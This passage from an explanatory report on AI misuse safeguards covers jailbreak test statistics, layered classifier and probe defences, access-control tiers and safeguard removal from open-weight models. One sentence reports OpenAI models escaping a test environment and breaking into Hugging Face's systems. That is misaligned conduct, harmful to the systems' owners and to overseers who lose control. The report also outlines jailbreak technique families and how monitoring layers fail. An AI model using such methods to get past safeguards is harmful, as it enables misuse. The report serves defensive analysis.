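The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For Anthropic's January 2026 result of no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, the bound is 3/198,000, or about 1.5 in 100,000. If the true rate were any higher, all 198,000 attempts would fail less than 5 per cent of the time.

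The attempts were not independent, though. Testers made them over about 1,700 hours, nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. If testers made 1,000 attempts at each distinct idea, they tried 198 ideas, and the bound on the chance that a new idea works would be 3/198, or 1.5 per cent, which is 1,000 times weaker. If the judge misses 24 per cent of real successes, the bound also rises from 3/n to about 3.9/n.

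The bound does not hold against adaptive attackers, because p changes from one attempt to the next. A thief might work through the 1,000 codes of a three-digit lock in order. After 990 failures, only ten codes are left, so the next try has a one in ten chance of success, but the rule would put that chance at no more than about 0.3 per cent. Someone attacking a model also learns from failures, though less neatly. The rule also doesn't cover methods that nobody had used during the test, such as the one UK AISI introduced a month after Anthropic's result.

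The rule suits FAR.AI's search much better, because the researchers drew their combinations at random. With no successes in 1,000, at most about 0.3 per cent of the possible combinations are likely to be universal against Fable 5. But there are more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 or more could still be universal.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Timm and colleagues tested models that now have successors. The security company Gray Swan publishes more recent figures, from its own tests of new models, on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Two of the tracker's benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt, which may span several messages, gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

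| Model, with date of report | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are for individual breaks, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks. A rate of 1.4 per cent is not negligible, because if attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 50 of them.

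Gray Swan also runs public competitions with cash prizes. In the latest, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8 per cent of attempts. The rates ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants achieved any breaks, but they averaged 133 each. The overall rate therefore overstates what most participants could do and is little help in judging the best of them. A developer worried about skilled attackers would learn more from the results of the top hundred participants.

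### Scores that mislead

A fixed list of jailbreak prompts becomes less informative as developers train against it. *aiXamine* (2026), a benchmark that scores models out of 100, includes both direct jailbreaks and an adaptive attack called PAIR, in which a second model keeps revising the prompt. Three models looked about equally safe on one fixed set of direct jailbreaks, where Grok 4.1 scored 99.1, GPT-5 scored 98.8 and Gemini 3 scored 94.9. Against PAIR, GPT-5 scored 75, Grok 4.1 scored 38 and Gemini 3 scored 20.

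Two open-weight Qwen3.5 models had the highest scores in the same benchmark, ahead of every closed model. They may well resist jailbreak prompts, but anyone who downloads them can alter the weights, and a test that uses only prompts doesn't measure whether their safeguards would survive that.

Judges that rely on an answer's opening can miss harmful details that follow an apology. They can also count an enthusiastic answer that contains nothing useful as a jailbreak, which makes an attack look stronger than it is. These false positives matter most for robust models, because real successes are so rare. In FAR.AI's hand-checked sample of 100 answers from GPT-5.5, the automated judges flagged two as jailbreaks, but the human reviewers found no jailbreaks in the sample. A published success rate of 1 or 2 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's error rate.

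The refusal rate is the most misleading score when used alone. FAR.AI gave each of its four main models 180 plainly harmful requests without a jailbreak, ten times each. No model ever complied, so all four had perfect scores, but the expert's combinations included 385 universal jailbreaks for one model and none for two others.

A developer can also raise the refusal rate by blocking more requests of every kind. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5, its safeguards stopped all the plain harmful requests before the model answered, but Anthropic had acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and also blocked benign requests. A refusal rate is therefore useful only alongside a measure of false positives. OpenAI reports both for biology. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of safe responses to severe requests fell from 95.8 to 94.3 per cent, while the share of benign requests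 that the model did not wrongly refuse rose from 91.7 to 98.9 per cent. Whether that was a good trade depends on how well the other safeguards catch the unsafe responses that the model still gives.

Test results can also become outdated while a product's name stays the same. On 7 August, three weeks after FAR.AI's test, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they switched users to a weaker model about 85 per cent less often, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This spared many people with ordinary health questions from being switched, but FAR.AI's biology result no longer describes the product they use. The same month, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in some products, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. A test report should therefore record the exact model version, the safeguard settings and the date,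 and a developer should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or loosens a safeguard.

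## Adding safeguards around the model

When testing reveals a weakness, the developer can retrain the model or change the system around it. Changing the system is usually quicker and easier to reverse. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) reports that developers rely more on measures added after training than on removing dangerous knowledge, because they can implement and assess the added measures more reliably. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring alongside work on the model.

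### One request through seven layers

Suppose a member of the criminal group in the hospital example asks a chatbot to fix a flaw in some web software. Near the end of the same message, he asks for code that exploits the flaw. The table shows how a system combining layers from several developers' products and proposals would handle his message.

| Layer | Information it uses | What can get past it | Delay, money and privacy |
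|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The request, and sometimes earlier messages | Disguised requests; tasks split between accounts | Short delay; a small model runs on all traffic; software scans every prompt |
| The model's own refusal | The whole conversation | Requests unlike those in its safety training | No added delay; retraining is expensive |
| Monitor of internal activity | Numbers the model computes as it reads and writes | Harm that the model does not represent as harm | Little delay or expense; needs recalibrating for each new model |
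| Output classifier | The answer the user would receive | Harmless-looking pieces that the user combines later | Delays the answer; runs on all traffic; software scans every answer |
| Fallback to a weaker model | A flag from another layer | Harm that the weaker model can also do | A second model has to answer; honest users get worse answers |
| Account review | A customer's activity over days or weeks | Attackers with several accounts or providers | Works after the event; needs paid staff, who may read stored conversations |
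| Suspension | The reviewer's findings | Attackers who open new accounts | Too late to recall earlier answers; mistakes cut off honest customers |

The message might pass the input classifier because most of it concerns ordinary repair work. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can also decode common encodings, read text inside images and take earlier messages into account. Blocking a message at this stage saves money because the large model doesn't run.

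If the model fails to refuse and starts writing the code, a probe may still catch it. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a probe reads these activations on every request and passes anything it flags to a second model, which judges the input and output. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the checks extend to files, search results, memory and connected tools. They take little extra compute because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed and the second model reads only what the probe flags.

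Timm and colleagues expect that probes will often be harder to bypass than filters that read only text, because disguising the words of a request may not change how the model represents it. Models often internally represent a request as harmful but comply anyway, and a probe could catch those failures. Developers can also monitor the model's written reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan before the answer appears, but only if the model writes the plan down.

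The output classifier checks what the user would receive, however they worded the request. Waiting for the complete answer makes the user wait too, but checking the text as it appears may let part of a harmful answer reach the screen before the classifier blocks it. Once either the probe or the output classifier flags the attack code, the system can refuse or hand the message to a weaker model.

These layers could all fail if the group split its project into 40 innocent-looking requests over two weeks. Account review has a better chance of catching the pattern, but it requires the company to store conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says it logs all human access to the data, does not train new models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI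 Security, Data Retention* (2026), advice to corporate buyers from the research firm Forrester, reports that the policy overrides existing contracts that promised business customers zero retention, and that these customers can't opt out. A law firm with strict confidentiality duties might have to avoid these models.

Suspending an account stops further help, but the attacker keeps any help already given. In the GAO tests, one company suspended the investigators' account only after they had obtained their plan. Some Boko Haram users moved to another account when a model refused. Identity checks would make switching accounts harder.

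### The safety margin and the weaker model

Many classifiers score each request by how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks requests. A low threshold creates a safety margin. Suppose a request for attack code scores 90 out of 100. If the system blocks everything above 80, an attacker needs a trick that lowers the score by 10 points. If it blocks everything above 50, the trick has to lower the score by 40 points. The lower threshold also blocks honest requests that score between 50 and 80.

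Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argues that a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests inside the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. It classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor. This reasoning is plausible for tricks that shift the classifier's score a little, but a margin does much less against a technique that makes the classifier misread a request completely.

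Fable 5's fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 made a large margin easier for users to accept, because they got an answer from a capable model instead of a refusal. Users normally received a notice, but Anthropic at first used hidden safeguards for some suspected attempts to copy the model. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* reports that after developers complained, Anthropic said it had made the wrong trade-off and moved to a visible fallback. This is fairer to honest customers, but it also shows attackers which wording the classifier caught.

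Switching to a fallback model limits harm only on tasks that the fallback can't do. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the disputed jailbreak, so switching models would not have blocked that help. Developers should therefore also test the fallback model for dangerous capabilities.

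At launch, fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, but the rate varied widely between users. Most biology and chemistry requests fell back, by design. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the fallback rate was 100 per cent on one benchmark, ProgramBench, and that professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were measuring.

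To relax Fable 5's biology safeguards in the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions. Fewer requests fell back to the weaker model after the update, partly because the classifier was better at separating harmless from dual-use requests and partly because Anthropic chose to block less. Professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

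### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier mostly flags honest people, because attackers are so rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 10 million requests a day include 100 malicious ones. A classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest:

Attacks blocked = 100 × 0.95 = 95

Harmless requests blocked = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

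Only about one in 530 flagged requests is malicious. If a person spent two minutes on each flagged request, reviewing one day's flags would take about 1,670 hours, which is a day's work for more than 200 reviewers.

A second classifier can shorten the queue. Suppose it examines only the flagged requests, clears 90 per cent of the harmless ones and keeps 95 per cent of the attacks. About 5,000 harmless requests and 90 attacks remain, and the reviewers need about 170 hours to check them. But the number of attacks that get through rises from five to about ten.

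Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, first posted in January 2024, proposes several such stages. Cheap monitors would scan everything, and more expensive ones would check a random sample plus whatever looked suspicious. People would then review perhaps the most suspicious 0.01 per cent of requests on the main service, or 1,000 a day in the hypothetical case. For a separate biology service, the provider would also check users' identities, charge perhaps five times as much to pay for the monitoring, and refer suspects to the FBI.

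The proposal relies on the fact that some kinds of misuse take many requests. Suppose that a biological weapon requires 100 requests and the monitoring catches each one with a probability of only 5 per cent. The chance of catching the user at least once is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 requests. If ten good answers are enough, the chance of catching the user falls to about 40 per cent. The formula also treats each request as an independent chance to catch the user, but a user who finds wording that gets past the monitors can keep using it. Even if every assumption held, an average of about one in 200 attackers would still escape. Redwood Research recognises this last problem and proposes tightening the system if serious cases accumulate.

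### When layers fail together

The value of defence in depth also depends on independence. As a second illustration, suppose that three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the three layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10 per cent of attacks get through, and the second and third layers add no protection. Real systems probably fall between this and the 0.1 per cent expected from independent layers. For example, if 2 per cent of attacks are in a language that none of the layers handles well, at least 2 per cent will get through, which is 20 times the figure for independent layers. Attackers who discover this will switch to that language, so the share will grow.

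Extra layers also add false positives. If each of the three layers wrongly blocks a different 0.5 per cent of harmless requests, together they block 1.5 per cent. A service that receives 10 million requests a day would wrongly block about 150,000 of them.

Developers can try to build layers that fail on different attacks. Redwood Research suggests building monitors on different models and varying their training data. Some monitors might read only the request and others only the answer, or the system might randomly reword the text before the monitors read it. An attacker then has to fool several different monitors at once, but each monitor has less information and may make more mistakes.

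The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests make it easier to find the weak component, while combined tests can reveal failures that appear only when the parts interact, such as an output classifier that never receives text from a connected tool. A developer that multiplies the separate miss rates without running the combined test assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and may greatly underestimate how often misuse gets past all of them.

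### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard in July 2026. The standard specifies attacks that a model should withstand and lets developers choose their defences. Version 1.0 covers the 67 techniques from the leaderboard tests, sorted into four groups, and combinations of those techniques.

| Group | Techniques | What they do |
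|---|---|---|
| Core strategies | 23 | Carry the harmful request, for instance inside a story or an unfinished document |
| Augmentations | 21 | Strengthen the attack, for instance with a persona or a false claim of authority |
| Transformations | 17 | Change the request's form, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image |
| Follow-ups | 6 | Add a fixed message after the first answer, for instance to ask for more detail |

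The standard requires developers to use "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably produces usable help. It covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. Because the standard, like the leaderboard, leaves out adaptive attacks, Timm and colleagues treat it as a minimum. A model that meets it may still be insecure, but a model that fails has weaknesses that better engineering could have prevented.

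They recommend five measures for reaching that floor:

- **Monitoring the model's reasoning.** This can expose harmful help even when the final answer is in code or another language.
- **Monitoring internal activity.** Probes can detect a harmful answer before the model has written the dangerous details.
- **Independent input and output filters.** These catch direct violations and known attack patterns, but disguised wording often gets past them, so they need other layers behind them.
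- **A firmer ranking of instructions.** Training should stop a user's message from switching off safety rules set by the developer.
- **Tests of combined attacks.** Developers should turn each successful jailbreak into a reusable template and include it in later tests.

Timm and colleagues report that several leading developers already run defences of this kind in production and have described them publicly. They trace the strongest systems on the leaderboard to more than a year of work, including Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered defences for ChatGPT Agent that July.

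This is good evidence that the defences are feasible, but it doesn't show that other companies could copy them quickly or cheaply. A published method doesn't provide trained staff or a year of collected attacks. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. A smaller developer may not have enough staff to do this.

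### Whether better engineering makes governance unnecessary

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." A sceptic of governance could go further and argue that companies should spend their money on classifiers instead of committees, written limits and deadlines.

Layered defences have improved enough that this argument deserves a serious answer. Gleave, who has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade, doubted until recently that developers could build effective defences against people using AI to cause harm, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests that an outside partner tried, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques. Rules alone would not have produced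 that result, and a company with weak safeguards needs engineers more urgently than another policy.

But somebody still has to decide where to set the margin. A stricter setting stops a few more attacks and blocks many more harmless requests. Engineers can measure both effects, but they can't determine from measurements alone whether stopping those attacks justifies blocking those requests. It probably does if each attack could contribute to a pandemic, and probably doesn't if each could deface a small website.

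In the process that UK AISI proposes for evaluating safeguards, developers state what requirements the safeguards must satisfy before the safeguards are tested. There is little agreement yet on what those requirements should be. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective or how they should strengthen as models improve.

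Better classifiers reduce the trade-off, as the August biology update did. They can't remove it for dual-use requests, such as questions about growing a pathogen for a live vaccine, because the text alone doesn't show who is asking.

The developer also decides which users false positives will affect. In June, Anthropic didn't yet have a biology classifier precise enough to let most harmless questions through. It could delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months, or release it with almost all biology blocked, and no test of the classifier could show which was fairer. Anthropic released the model, so programmers and office workers got it sooner, while biologists got a weaker one for their work.

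Customers have little control over such choices. Forrester points out that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of these safeguards without "any real public governance structure", although its business customers depend on them. It also expects security teams to start sharing prompts that get around the fallback. If Forrester is right, an overly large margin will encourage honest professionals to look for jailbreaks, and reviewers will have to tell them apart from criminals. A developer could reduce this incentive by publishing false positive rates for the professions most affected and answering appeals within a fixed time.

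Alerts also need people who can act on them. A classifier might correctly flag an attack on a Saturday night, but the attacker can carry on if nobody on duty has the authority to suspend the account. Somebody also has to be responsible for noticing when classifiers aren't running. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, for example, did not run on contractor traffic for 11 months.

Redwood Research's proposal is mostly technical, but it includes a rule that applies to the whole biology service. If the company's referrals led to more than three open FBI investigations into attempted bioweapon construction, the company would have to shut the service down or make the monitoring substantially more reliable. The proposal doesn't name anyone who would have to give that order.

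## Deciding who may use dangerous capabilities, and what open weights change

A filter that checks only the text of a request can't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Asking users to explain themselves adds little, because anyone can claim to work in security, as the GTG-1002 operators did. Some developers now look beyond the prompt for evidence about the user.

### Matching the user to the request

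Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, set out a general scheme for doing this. Wybitul argues that existing safeguards either ignore context or infer it from words that the attacker wrote. Unlearning takes knowledge away from the virologist and the terrorist alike, while refusal training and classifiers have only the user's word about who is asking. The proposed system would work as follows:

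1. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each requires, so that people can obtain them ahead of time.
2. An outside company that already verifies identities checks the user. For high-risk categories it confirms an organisational email address and asks an authorised representative whether the person belongs there.
3. While the model writes its answer, a classifier assigns the answer to a category.
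4. The system compares the category with the user's credentials. A verified user gets the answer, and the system logs it. An unverified user gets a refusal that names the missing credential. If the classifier is unsure, the answer continues but goes to later review.

Under this scheme, everyday questions need no credential, and nobody gets help with clearly harmful ones. It also makes it harder to split a dangerous project into innocent-looking parts, because even a fairly mundane question about viral proteins could require a link to a research institution, which would also shut out curious students who lack one.

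Suppose 1,000 people a day send the same request for code that exploits a known flaw, and 990 are defenders and 10 are attackers. A system that reads only the text can answer everyone or no one. If 90 per cent of the defenders and one attacker hold a credential, a system that checks credentials answers 891 defenders and one attacker. But if attackers obtain credentials as easily as defenders do, nine of the ten attackers get the code, and the check mainly inconveniences the 99 defenders without a credential.

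The third step still needs a classifier, which may be less capable than the model it monitors. Wybitul suggests training the model so that its knowledge of a risky field collects in a small module behind a gate. To use that knowledge, the model would have to open the gate, which would trigger the credential check. Researchers have created specialised modules of this kind in smaller models, but Wybitul proposes the gated version only in theory. Companies have deployed ordinary classifiers.

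### Project Glasswing and the two versions of one model

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model could build complete attacks on software without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld it from the public and offered it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to a vetted group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. The group included about 40 organisations at that point, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

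When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for a small number of life scientists, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still in place. A gene therapy researcher could then get help designing a virus shell but not breaking into a server. This follows the security principle of least privilege, which gives each user only the access a task requires.

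The split let Anthropic release Fable 5 while its classifiers were still blocking many harmless requests, because some of the professionals most affected by those errors had another way to get access. Anthropic said it would add partners in consultation with the US government and create a more systematic way for security organisations to apply. Until that application process exists, a competent firm outside the programme gets the public version, including the block on authorised break-in tests that Anthropic's cyber policy describes as temporary.

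### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI opened its programme to more people and varied what each could do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw. By default, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the demonstration and a vulnerable test server to run it on, but would not try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialist teams, would do that too. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

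OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers. The table covers some of the models the company lists, as of the end of November 2026.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Not applicable | Individuals, companies, governments | Businesses and other enterprises |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
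| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The newest and most capable models require the higher tier, so a security team with Blue approval may see refusals return when it upgrades to a newer model. Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular staff or projects. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for others, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Some safeguards remain even in the Red tier.

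### What an identity check can miss

A credential shows who opened an account, which may not be who is using it. Small chances of theft add up across accounts, as they do across jailbreak attempts. If a thief has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of taking over each account in a year, the probability of at least one theft is under 10 per cent with 100 accounts but about 63 per cent with 1,000. A trusted programme therefore needs better account security each time it expands. Since 1 June 2026 OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to have logins that resist phishing, in which a fake page tricks people into revealing a password. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing. OpenAI also accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

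These measures do little to stop insiders or front companies. A dishonest analyst at an approved firm passes every identity check, and so does a real company that an intelligence service set up as a front. Verification probably deters small criminal groups more than states. Logs can help investigators after misuse, and an employer can limit how many staff have access, but OpenAI then depends on the employer to choose trustworthy people.

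Even an honest, verified user may lack permission to attack a particular system. In OpenAI's example, the user named the target website in the prompt, but users can lie about their target as easily as about their profession. OpenAI says that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Customers could, for example, register their systems beforehand and prove that they control them, as website owners already do to get security certificates.

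Verification also links sensitive questions to named people. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers Mythos 5, and Forrester warns that safety monitoring now exists alongside "potential government visibility". For a company searching its own products for flaws, the stored conversations amount to a list of ways to attack it. OpenAI does not include zero retention with Daybreak approval, but customers can use zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber if they set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. This suggests a provider can do at least some monitoring without keeping conversations in the usual way.

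### Who gets left out, and who decides

The Chinese company Z.ai publishes the GLM series of open-weight models. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that it had argued for giving open-source developers and small security teams advanced defensive tools too, instead of leaving a few closed-model companies in control of them. The complaint has some merit, because an individual can't apply for Daybreak Red, however skilled, and a check based on institutional email favours people at established institutions. Wybitul concedes that access controls create inequities. Researchers outside the United States face added uncertainty because Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US export order of June 2026.

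In summer 2026, some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face said that it investigated the breach with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 after the guardrails on US models had blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An access programme that takes weeks to approve defenders is useless to those who apply during an attack. Providers could pre-approve incident response teams, or offer fast temporary approval with close monitoring.

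The vendor also controls access to a market in which it competes. OpenAI sells Daybreak as a cybersecurity suite, and its approval criteria include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large firm can show this ability more easily than a newcomer, and a rejected applicant may suspect a commercial motive.

Supporters of these programmes can answer that the alternatives are worse, because without verification the provider must either refuse all the defenders in the earlier example or help all the attackers. OpenAI accepts individuals in its lower tier, and it gives selected maintainers of important open-source projects conditional access to a tool that finds and repairs flaws. The published requirements and outside verifiers in Wybitul's proposal would also reduce the vendor's discretion. These arguments justify restricting access, but rejected applicants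 still need a written reason and an appeal heard by someone outside the sales and product teams.

### A downloaded model has no gate

Suppose the group targeting the hospital fails every identity check. It can still download an open-weight model and run it on rented machines, where no provider reviews its account or inspects its requests. Of the seven layers in the earlier example, only the model's refusal necessarily comes with the download, and the group can remove that with further training.

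People routinely remove safeguards from open-weight models. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face deliberately tuned to lack safeguards (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, 2025). Many are labeled "abliterated", meaning that someone has erased the internal direction that produces refusals. In January 2026, Vicens reported that researchers had identified hundreds of models running on private servers with their guardrails removed (*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*). Criminals can also hijack such servers and use somebody else's model.

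Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights became public in August 2026, is a highly capable example. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a developer's blog post on Anthropic's analysis, reports that removing the safeguards altogether costs about $1,200. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers reached a similar conclusion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host such a model themselves can still circumvent its safeguards (CAISI, 2026).

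### How far behind the open models are

Access control on closed models still delays attackers until open models can do the same things. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put that delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

| Open model and what testers measured | Closed model with similar results | Approximate delay |
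|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3, building attacks on known flaws (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview | Nearly 5 months |

UK AISI's long simulated attack has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the institute estimates an expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute considers this comparison weaker than the one for short tasks because it has fewer such networks. None of the networks has active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against an alert security team.

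The comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview rests mainly on ExploitBench, where models must build a working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second test, of 100 tasks on open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 per cent and Mythos Preview on 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Even these low rates are useful to an attacker, who can discard the failures and use an attack that works.

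One open model's progress is weak evidence about the others. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Closed models had also advanced by August, when Anthropic's partners had already had access to Mythos 5 for two months.

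Open models also trail closed ones outside cybersecurity. In October, MIT Technology Review found that the eight highest-ranked models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed and that open models trailed by a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, from the same month, reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is closing its capability gap with the United States. That gap is distinct from the one between open and closed models, but the two overlap because Chinese companies make several of the strongest open models.

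### The case for openness

Open weights solve several of the problems that gatekeeping creates. They offer privacy and access for researchers, and a vendor can't raise the price of a saved copy, change it or withdraw it. Open models also tend to be cheaper, which matters to a small company that wants to test its own network. A full run of UK AISI's long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either of the two Claude models.

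The case for open weights is also political. The NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that open weights bring less wealthy groups into AI research and take some control of the market away from a few large developers. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power.

Some supporters add that openness makes software safer because many people can find and fix its flaws. As with open-source software, openness helps people find flaws in models, but it helps much less with fixing them. Most users of a software project want to install its updates, but a criminal with a saved copy of a model has no reason to install one that restores its refusals.

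Commercial interests affect both sides. A source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months, as Lawfare recounts. Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of American open models, heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. These interests are a reason to prefer the government institutes' measurements where available, but they don't make either side's argument wrong.

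### What a developer can still do before release

Developers can keep a dangerous model closed, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This is the only option that preserves monitoring, account bans and later repairs. But one company can't decide for the others, so withholding a model mostly gains time, nearly five months in that case.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data makes safeguards harder to remove, because a person who downloads the model has to teach it something it never learned. Casper reports that this improves resistance to tampering roughly tenfold. But current techniques withstand only a few dozen to perhaps a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, which takes little work for anyone with suitable hardware. Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity, because the skills for attacking software are close to those for writing it. A developer can still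 choose not to train for attack skills directly, as Z.ai did.

In a staged release, the developer gives partners early access and publishes the weights later. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners controlled access. Two weeks is enough for partners to find some urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to install a fix. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people modified and used the model once the weights were public.

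The delay is most useful if the developer tests the model as an attacker would eventually run it, with the refusals trained away. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this baseline moves as new models are released and that no outsider oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable tests. When limits depend on competitors' models, the total risk can grow without anyone approving it. A fixed capability limit for open release, with an outside check, would prevent this among developers who accept it.

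### Preparing for models that nobody can recall

The last option is to make attacks less damaging, whichever model an attacker has. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate has to move beyond denying attackers access to the best models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) pairs openness, where the risks are manageable, with investment in public institutions that can monitor and respond to misuse. Glasswing also fits this approach, because attackers who later download GLM-5.3 can't exploit flaws that defenders have already repaired. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for bugs, and says its models have found more than 2,400.

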